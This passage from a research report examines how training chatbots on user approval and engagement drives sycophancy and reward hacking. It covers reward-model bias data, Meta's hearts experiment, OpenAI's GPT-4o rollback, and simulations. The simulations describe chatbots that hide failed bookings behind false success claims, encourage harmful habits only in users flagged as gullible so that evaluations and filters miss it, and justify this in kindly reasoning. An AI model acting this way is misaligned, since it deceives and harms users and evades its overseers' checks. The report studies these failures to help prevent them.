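| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | Not significantly different from no instructions |

The objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model with no special instructions. But the extra sycophancy didn't raise users' satisfaction ratings. This suggests that ratings may push an assistant towards moderate agreement without rewarding complete agreement. However, the instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so the objective version may have lost points for sounding cold. The team measured accuracy on separate questions, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

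People sometimes value disagreement more when they have a problem to solve. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on tasks with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and they rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and helping them improve. But one participant wrongly believed that his model was not overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work on new data), and he called the chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted him. A thumbs-down from him would have penalised a correct answer.

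### From approval to recorded ratings

Users' approval becomes training data only if they record it. Participants in an experiment have to fill in a questionnaire, but most chatbot users never click a rating button. Users may also fail to blame the chatbot for its sycophancy. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* thought the sycophantic chatbot had been less useful because he had asked it uninformed questions. A user who blames his own prompts has little reason to click thumbs-down. Claude users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, which at least suggests that ratings don't reliably penalise sycophancy.

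Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in three datasets where people had chosen between answers. Paid workers made the choices in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who bring their own questions to a public site, and Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. An automatic grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one:

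| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters prefer agreement only modestly overall, and much of that preference appears where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the simple theory that raters reward all flattery. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying for a company that trains on thumbs data, because Arena voters, like users who give a thumbs-up, usually judge answers to their own questions. These voters preferred agreement most strongly on invalid moral and personal claims. But the two answers in each Arena comparison usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may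 also have been better in other ways.

Even sensible ratings can teach a reward model the wrong lesson. In an invented dataset, users are right 80 percent of the time. When they are right, raters choose the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, and when they are wrong, in only 45 percent. Overall, agreement wins

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 45\% = 57\%$$

of the time. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will learn to favour agreement everywhere, including with mistaken users, although the raters themselves preferred to correct them.

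### Reward models that favour a mistaken user

Real reward models make this kind of error even when they can recognise the correct answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions that each could answer correctly on its own. The team then added a user's suggestion to the question and checked whether the reward model gave its highest score to the answer the user had suggested:

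| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal figures would be 0 and 100 percent. Four of the five did much better than DeBERTa, an older model, but all of them still favoured many wrong answers just because the user had suggested them.

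Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias with a method that had worked for simpler ones, such as a preference for long answers. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, $h$. To correct for length, the team averaged these lists for wordy answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of $h$ that lay along it:

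$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the length bias without significantly harming the reward model's general accuracy. With sycophancy, the team could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct users or causing other problems. A user's agreement with an answer is often evidence that it is correct, so the useful signal and the bias lie in much the same direction.

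### What training does with a small preference

Training can turn a small preference in the reward model into a large change in behaviour. In a common form of reinforcement learning, engineers penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting version. If training works perfectly, it changes the odds that the model agrees with a mistaken user as follows:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

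The two rewards are $r_{\text{agree}}$ for endorsing the mistake and $r_{\text{correct}}$ for correcting it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model starts out endorsing half of users' mistakes and $\beta$ is 0.05, training raises that share to 88 percent when the reward for agreeing is higher by 0.1, and lowers it to 12 percent when the reward for correcting is higher by 0.1. Training therefore favors whichever answer the reward model scores higher when the user is wrong, and a small difference in score can have a large effect.

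Experiments have found that optimizing for a reward model's scores can either increase or reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 32 answers to each question and used the reward model for Claude 2 to choose the best one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen ones became less likely to repeat users' mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat them, and its feedback on users' work became more biased. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

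Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how training can amplify a preference that no human rater expressed. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions included rewarding responses that "validate their views". The team then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using an AI grader that followed these instructions, and compared them with versions trained on instructions that prioritised the opposite values. After 10 training steps, the rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.34 percentage points, averaged over 20 values. After 1,000 steps they differed by 2.95 points, with all 20 differences in the same direction. But the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in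 both directions.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the best evidence against blaming ratings. It studies three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example answers to users' requests (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour answers that won a comparison over those that lost (preference training).

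The team measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer when challenged, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or was sycophantic when giving personal advice:

| Test and model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
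| Abandons a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agrees with opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Agrees with opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sycophantic advice: SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Sycophantic advice: OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Sycophantic advice: Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

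After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

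Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with users, then measured how strongly samples of the data activated it. Examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training scored broadly the same, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family all came from supervised fine-tuning. In the preference data, answers that won comparisons still scored higher on average than those that lost, so this data did favour sycophancy to some extent.

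Some of the later increases may be larger than they look, because scores move less near their ceiling. Preference training raised Tülu 3's agreement with opinions from 84.8 to 92.0 percent. That is only 7.2 points, but it roughly doubles the odds of agreeing.

The study also can't rule out an indirect effect of ratings. Stronger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the text used for supervised fine-tuning, and a small model could become sycophantic by imitating them. The three models' published recipes didn't use thumbs data from a live product, and the models may differ from much larger commercial ones. The study gives good reason to doubt that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company added a reward for thumbs-up. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a more direct test of that.

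A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A company that removed every biased rating from its training data would still have this problem.

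### Flattery as a reward to the rater

Amazon sellers rewarded reviewers with free products. A flattering assistant also rewards its rater, but the reward is part of the answer being rated. Cheng and colleagues describe validation as a psychological reward, because people value seeing themselves as generous and moral. In both cases, the rater receives something pleasant that isn't evidence of the quality the rating is supposed to measure.

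Raters' sincerity does little to prevent biased ratings. Some Amazon reviewers who consistently gave free products five stars believed they were being honest. Similarly, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", even when the chatbots just repeated the participants' own views.

Research on incentivized reviews also suggests where user ratings of AI models will be most biased. Giving reviewers free products inflated the ratings of the worst products most, and flattery may work in a similar way. An honest assistant and a sycophantic one will both praise a good business plan, so the sycophantic one gains little extra approval. It gains more when the plan is bad, because only it will praise the plan, and that praise is the answer most likely to harm the user.

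Training on user ratings can make flattery more common even if the company's engineers dislike it and users never asked for it, whereas Amazon sellers chose to give products away in exchange for reviews.

Reviewers who depended on sellers for more free products risked losing them by writing a negative review, but a chatbot user who clicks thumbs-down has already read the compliment and will probably get another. Flattery is therefore closer to a gift than to a reward for a good rating.

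Validation can also be part of what a user wants. Getting a blender for free has no bearing on how well it blends, but someone who writes to a chatbot after a bereavement may reasonably value feeling understood. A company therefore has to judge when comfort served the user and when it replaced advice the user needed, rather than subtracting all approval that comes from validation as bias.

Amazon could also separate many incentivized reviews from the rest because reviewers disclosed them. Flattery comes with no such disclosure, and most of an assistant's answers may contain some. Comparing two answers to the same message doesn't remove the effect of flattery either, because one answer may flatter more than the other.

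Amazon Vine kept sellers away from reviewers. An AI company could similarly ask people outside the conversation to judge the assistant's answers, because the assistant wasn't flattering them. But when Sharma and colleagues tried this with common misconceptions, these judges became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder to spot.

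## What happened when models were trained on user approval

Companies rarely publish what happens when they train a chatbot on its users' approval. Meta has reported an experiment with heart reactions, OpenAI has explained a ChatGPT update that it withdrew, and Williams and colleagues have simulated repeated rounds of rating and retraining. All three cases involved reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training signal in ways its designers did not want.

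### Three versions of Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned each user to one version and counted hearts on at least a million prompts per version.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
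| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because the versions differed only in that weight, the experiment is good evidence that training on predicted hearts caused the increase. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 37 percent for the larger rise and under 1 to 19 percent for the smaller one. The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals show, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

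The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues compared the answers and found that tone changed the most. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about as long as before.

Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 percent at the lower weight and 16 percent at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The difference between two scores means more because Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on annotators' comparisons, so $\sigma(\text{difference})$ estimates how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. The largest difference is 0.25, and $\sigma(0.25) \approx 0.56$, so annotators would prefer a typical answer from the version trained without hearts to one from the higher-weight version about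 56 percent of the time. Against the lower-weight version, the figure is about 52 percent.

Some of this loss may have come from giving helpfulness less relative weight, regardless of what hearts reward. Adding a weight of 0.3 for hearts cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70 to 54 percent, and Han and colleagues think some trade-off is unavoidable when the amount of training is fixed. Training a fourth version with an unrelated third reward would have shown how much of the drop came from the lower share.

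### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

In Meta's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, when the assistant's latest reply is likely to be a farewell. The heart may be for help that came several messages earlier.

The reward model correctly learned that farewells predict hearts, and reinforcement learning then rewarded farewells. Satisfied users are more likely to end a chat with a warm goodbye and a heart, but adding a goodbye to a chat does not make the user satisfied. The same mistake probably explains why both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. A question invites the user to continue, and users still in the middle of a conversation leave fewer hearts.

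In one example from Han and colleagues, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the assistant said goodbye each time.

These farewells were the most visible failure, but they explain little of the rise in hearts. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2.1 percentage points. If each of those extra replies was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart, they would have raised the total by only about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent rise must have come from other changes, such as the more cheerful tone.

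Han and colleagues saw reward hacking only at the higher weight, where the assistant repeated its farewells. But more than 60 percent of the increase in "bye" had already happened at the lower weight. Someone reading sample conversations could easily miss a phrase going from one in 140 replies to one in 50.

### What a correlation of 0.95 measured

Before training on the hearts, the team checked whether the reward model could predict them. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts Meta had seen when testing that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

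However, both sides of this comparison measure hearts, so even perfect predictions would not show whether the answers were good in other respects. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They recommend using the reward model to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

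Meta had not trained the ten earlier versions on the reward model's scores. Versions that differ for other reasons may earn more hearts because their answers are better. A model trained directly on the score can also raise it by adding farewells and exclamation marks.

The reward model still predicted hearts fairly well while helpfulness fell. Its average score rose by 18 percent at the lower weight and 33 percent at the higher one, while hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. The gaps between the increases in score and hearts are within the margin of error. A company that checked only the accuracy of its predictions would therefore have found nothing wrong.

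### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them in one update. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, with newer data and changes to memory and the use of feedback. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the final version. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidates to the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried those on some users. The winner was a version known internally as HH, whose answers users preferred. Users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

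Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that it had not explicitly asked testers to look for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update because users in the test had liked it.

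The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems with the model, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

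If users like flattery, the ratings, comparisons and usage figures from OpenAI's A/B tests can all improve as a model becomes more sycophantic, so a larger test would not have exposed the problem.

The complaints were also a biased sample of opinion, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who chose to speak up just as reviewers do. Most people may have been happy with the update. The stronger argument for withdrawing it was that what the model told people was bad for them, whether or not they liked it.

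### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI is more certain about what it did than about why the model changed:

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI states it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As fact |
| The new model was noticeably more sycophantic | As fact |
| OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release | As fact |
| The combined changes weakened the primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check | As a belief |
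| User ratings amplified the shift | As likely |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | In some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It could have measured the new reward's effect by retraining the model without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they don't describe an experiment that supports this.

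Testing changes separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.25 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.10. The honest answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher.

The version that OpenAI restored is also evidence that the new reward was not the only cause. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored, partly to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. If OpenAI first added the new reward in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic.

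That version isn't a clean comparison, though, because user ratings may have influenced earlier models in some other way. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, says the company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models in general.

### What OpenAI has said about user ratings since

In that first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Days later, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more attention to testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates.

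OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, but it did not say what had changed. OpenAI has not said in any of these statements that it has stopped using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and its data policy still allows training on rated conversations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much these ratings now influence ChatGPT.

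Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help if people tire of flattery, but some don't seem to. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used the model every day, and some protested partly because the newer model seemed cold. They may have valued other things about GPT-4o besides its agreeableness, but a measure of their long-term satisfaction would probably have favoured it over the newer model.

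### Simulated users who reward bad advice

OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if a company kept retraining on new ratings instead. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training had made it behave well in nearly all of their tests, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on those labels with KTO.

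The team created the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels this way because the simulators were bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. It tested four settings:

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encouraging the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure |
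| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking | Persuading the user to do it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also increased in Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In the booking setting, users couldn't see the tool's error message, and they tended to give low ratings when the chatbot reported it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

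### How an average can hide harm to 2 percent of users

Probably not everyone with a gambling problem would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers ran versions of the therapy setting in which most users rated such encouragement badly and as few as 2 percent rated it well. The chatbot could read short notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot keeps in its memory. The notes described the users who rated it well as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

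After training, the chatbot encouraged the harmful habits of the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this:

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the susceptible 2% | Rating from the other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 3 | 3.12 |
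| Encouragement only for the susceptible | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The company would notice if the chatbot encouraged everyone, because the average would collapse. Encouraging only the susceptible users raises the average slightly, which looks like a modest improvement. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones, and might dismiss one or two as isolated mistakes.

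Standard safety tests also missed the problem. Williams and colleagues gave their models two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2 percent of users had rewarded it, the models scored no worse than the original model. The tests contain no notes about gullible users, so they rarely trigger the behaviour.

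The chatbot could use almost any difference between users to decide how to treat them. In one test, half of the users were susceptible, and the only difference in the notes about them was a suggestion that they liked red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to the users who liked red. In another test, it started with identical information about every user, so it had to tell them apart by their replies. It gave harmful advice in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with the others. Removing sensitive details from a chatbot's memory might therefore do little to stop it from targeting susceptible users.

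### Why added safety training and filtering only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, probably because they covered different situations from the therapy conversations. A model can learn to behave well in the situations in the safety examples and still encourage gambling when a user's notes suggest this will earn a high rating. The added examples did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which made the models look safer than they were.

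The team then had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead. Suppose that 100 highly rated conversations include 60 with a false claim, 30 with discouragement and 10 honest ones. A filter that removes 95 percent of the false claims but only 10 percent of the discouragement leaves 3 conversations with a false claim, 27 with discouragement and 10 honest ones. Discouragement then makes up 68 percent of the examples that the chatbot learns to copy, up from 30 percent.

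Amazon's ban on incentivized reviews had a similar weakness, since sellers could still buy undisclosed ones. A filter for training data has an extra problem, because the next version of the chatbot learns from whatever the filter misses.

The filter missed subtle cases. It let through many conversations in which the chatbot hid the booking tool's errors, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see those errors and that hiding one was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings it removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

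Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not have revealed the problem either. When the team asked a trained model to write out its reasons before answering, those reasons almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. A model can therefore produce a kind explanation for behaviour it learned because users rated it well. This isn't proof of a hidden plan, since written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

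### What simulated users cannot show

The simulations show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not how common it would be. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. The booking tool failed constantly, and users who took up a harmful activity enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The models playing the users may also have rewarded flattery more or less reliably than people would.

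The simulated ratings were also far more plentiful than real ones, since every conversation received a score, whereas Meta's users left a heart on about one message in a thousand. If 2 percent of users were susceptible and as likely as anyone else to leave a heart, they would leave only about 20 hearts in a million messages from all users. That might be too few for a reward model to learn from, although a large company collects many millions of messages, and dependent users may chat and react more than others.

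Testing this on people would mean giving some of them advice the researchers expected to be harmful, which would be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues cite another team's study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people rating their answers to factual and coding questions. That makes it more plausible that models would deceive real raters, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would single out vulnerable users.

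### What optimization adds to a bias in the ratings

User approval was misleading for a different reason in each case. The main reason at Meta was when users left hearts, at OpenAI it was probably what users liked to hear, and in the booking simulation it was what users couldn't see. Meta's experiment is the best evidence that training on approval changes a real product, because nothing else differed between its versions. The GPT-4o update involved far more people, but OpenAI changed several things at once. The simulations produced the worst behaviour, but their conditions were the least realistic.

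Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically what training does with such a signal. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training on people's preferences. Let $P_{\text{old}}$ be the probability that a model agrees with a mistaken user before training and $P_{\text{new}}$ the probability afterwards. For light training, the change is approximately

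$$P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}} \approx \eta\,P_{\text{old}}(1-P_{\text{old}})\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{correct}}$ are the reward model's average scores for answers that agree with the mistake and answers that correct it. The constant $\eta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. It is the inverse of $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

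Optimization therefore amplifies a bias already in the reward but doesn't create one. The size of the change also depends on how often the model already agrees. If $\eta$ is 1 and agreeing answers score 0.2 higher, a model that agrees with 50 percent of mistakes will go on to agree with about 55 percent, while one that agrees with 1 percent will rise to only about 1.2 percent.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward's bias predicts the direction in which agreement changes. They used a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, and for each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on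 the questions where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others.

Repeated training can make a rare behaviour common. Meta's method generated four answers at a time and trained the assistant on the best-scoring one. If a reply with "bye" always won, a single round of selection would raise its share from 0.72 percent to

$$1 - (1 - 0.0072)^4 \approx 2.9\%$$

A second round, starting from the new share, would raise it to 11 percent, and a third to 37 percent. Meta's assistant reached only 2.8 percent after roughly 10,000 updates, presumably because "bye" didn't always win and because the other rewards and the penalty for drifting limited the increase. OpenAI's suspicion that it had weakened its primary reward is plausible because those restraints matter a great deal.

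Stronger training can even reverse the direction of a change. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90 percent of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the other 10 percent, which are unusually charming, score 3, so agreeing answers average 0.75. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, light training with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers that to 49.4 percent, but strong training with $\eta = 2$ raises it to 85 percent because it gives the few very high scores much more influence. So if a company sees sycophancy fall slightly at a low weight, it could be wrong to expect a further fall at a higher weight.

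User ratings may be riskier to optimize than paid annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the same person writes the message and judges the answer, since someone with a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. Users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are nearly always rating answers to their own messages, but the team did not test whether this strengthens the bias. Williams and colleagues add that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas with access to a user's messages and memory, it can learn what works on that person.

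## When the aim is to keep people using the product

A company can learn from its users without asking for ratings by recording how long they stay and whether they come back. It has these figures for everyone, including the many people who never click a rating button, so they avoid much of the selection bias in thumbs data. But the figures measure engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, and people can use a product a lot without liking it or benefiting from it.

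### Approval, engagement and benefit

Approval is whether users like an answer, and benefit is whether they end up better off. Both often go together with engagement, but some invented cases show how they can come apart:

| Case | Approval | Engagement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets the right spreadsheet formula, says thanks and leaves | High | Low | High |
| A user sends 20 messages about a bug because every suggested fix fails | Low | High | Low |
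| A user enjoys chatting with a fictional character until 3 a.m. and regrets it every morning | High | High | Low |
| A chatbot correctly warns that a business plan will lose money, and the annoyed user switches to a competitor | Low | Low | High |

A user who makes a shorter visit can also be more likely to return. The user with the spreadsheet stayed for a minute, but may return tomorrow because the formula worked. Companies call the share of users who return after a given time "retention", and many consider it a better sign of a good product than time spent.

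### Two routes from engagement into training

The direct approach is to train a reward model to predict whether the user will keep chatting or come back. Retention is hard to use this way because whether a user returns next week depends on dozens of answers and on what else is happening in their life.

In the indirect route, a company trains on approval but chooses which kind of approval to use by checking what predicts retention. Meta picked hearts partly because they predicted retention. Han and colleagues found that a 10-point higher share of hearts on a new user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of returning in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. A company also takes an indirect route when it trains several versions and releases the one that people use most. OpenAI looks at usage patterns, among other results, in its A/B tests.

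A company can also train for engagement indirectly, which is harder to notice. Suppose one button mostly records whether an answer was accurate and another whether it was warm. If warmth predicts return visits better, the company will train on the second button, and its chatbot will become warmer. The company has then used engagement to choose what the chatbot learns, even though the training data contains no engagement figures.

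### Users who do more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company that only wants to make its users happy can still make them worse off if it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. The paper models people whose actions don't match their preferences, and introduces the model with the example of a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

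In the model, each user has impulsive and reflective preferences, and the reflective ones count as what the user really wants. The user looks at items one at a time. After each item, the user still has a use for more with probability $q$, so they benefit from $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Each of these is worth $\bar v$ but means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

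Once users have had enough, impulse may keep them there. Each item has a probability $p$ of tempting them on to the next one, a property that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which cost $W$ each and are worth nothing. The expected length of a visit, $T$, and its net benefit, $S$, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

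If $S$ would be negative, the reflective side sees this coming and the user stays away, so both are zero.

Here is an example for a chatbot, with invented numbers and $W$ set to 1:

| Version | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Answers per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Useful for more tasks | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
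| Very moreish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Too moreish | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 10 | 2.0 |

The second and third versions both lengthen visits from five answers to six, but one makes users better off and the other worse off, and the company can't tell them apart by visit length. If it keeps making the chatbot more moreish, visits get longer until $p$ reaches about 0.71, where the benefit is zero. Just beyond that, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

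Users spend the longest per visit with the padded version, although they never lose control. It spreads the same help over more answers, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Padding may be the more common danger for a chatbot that people use for work.

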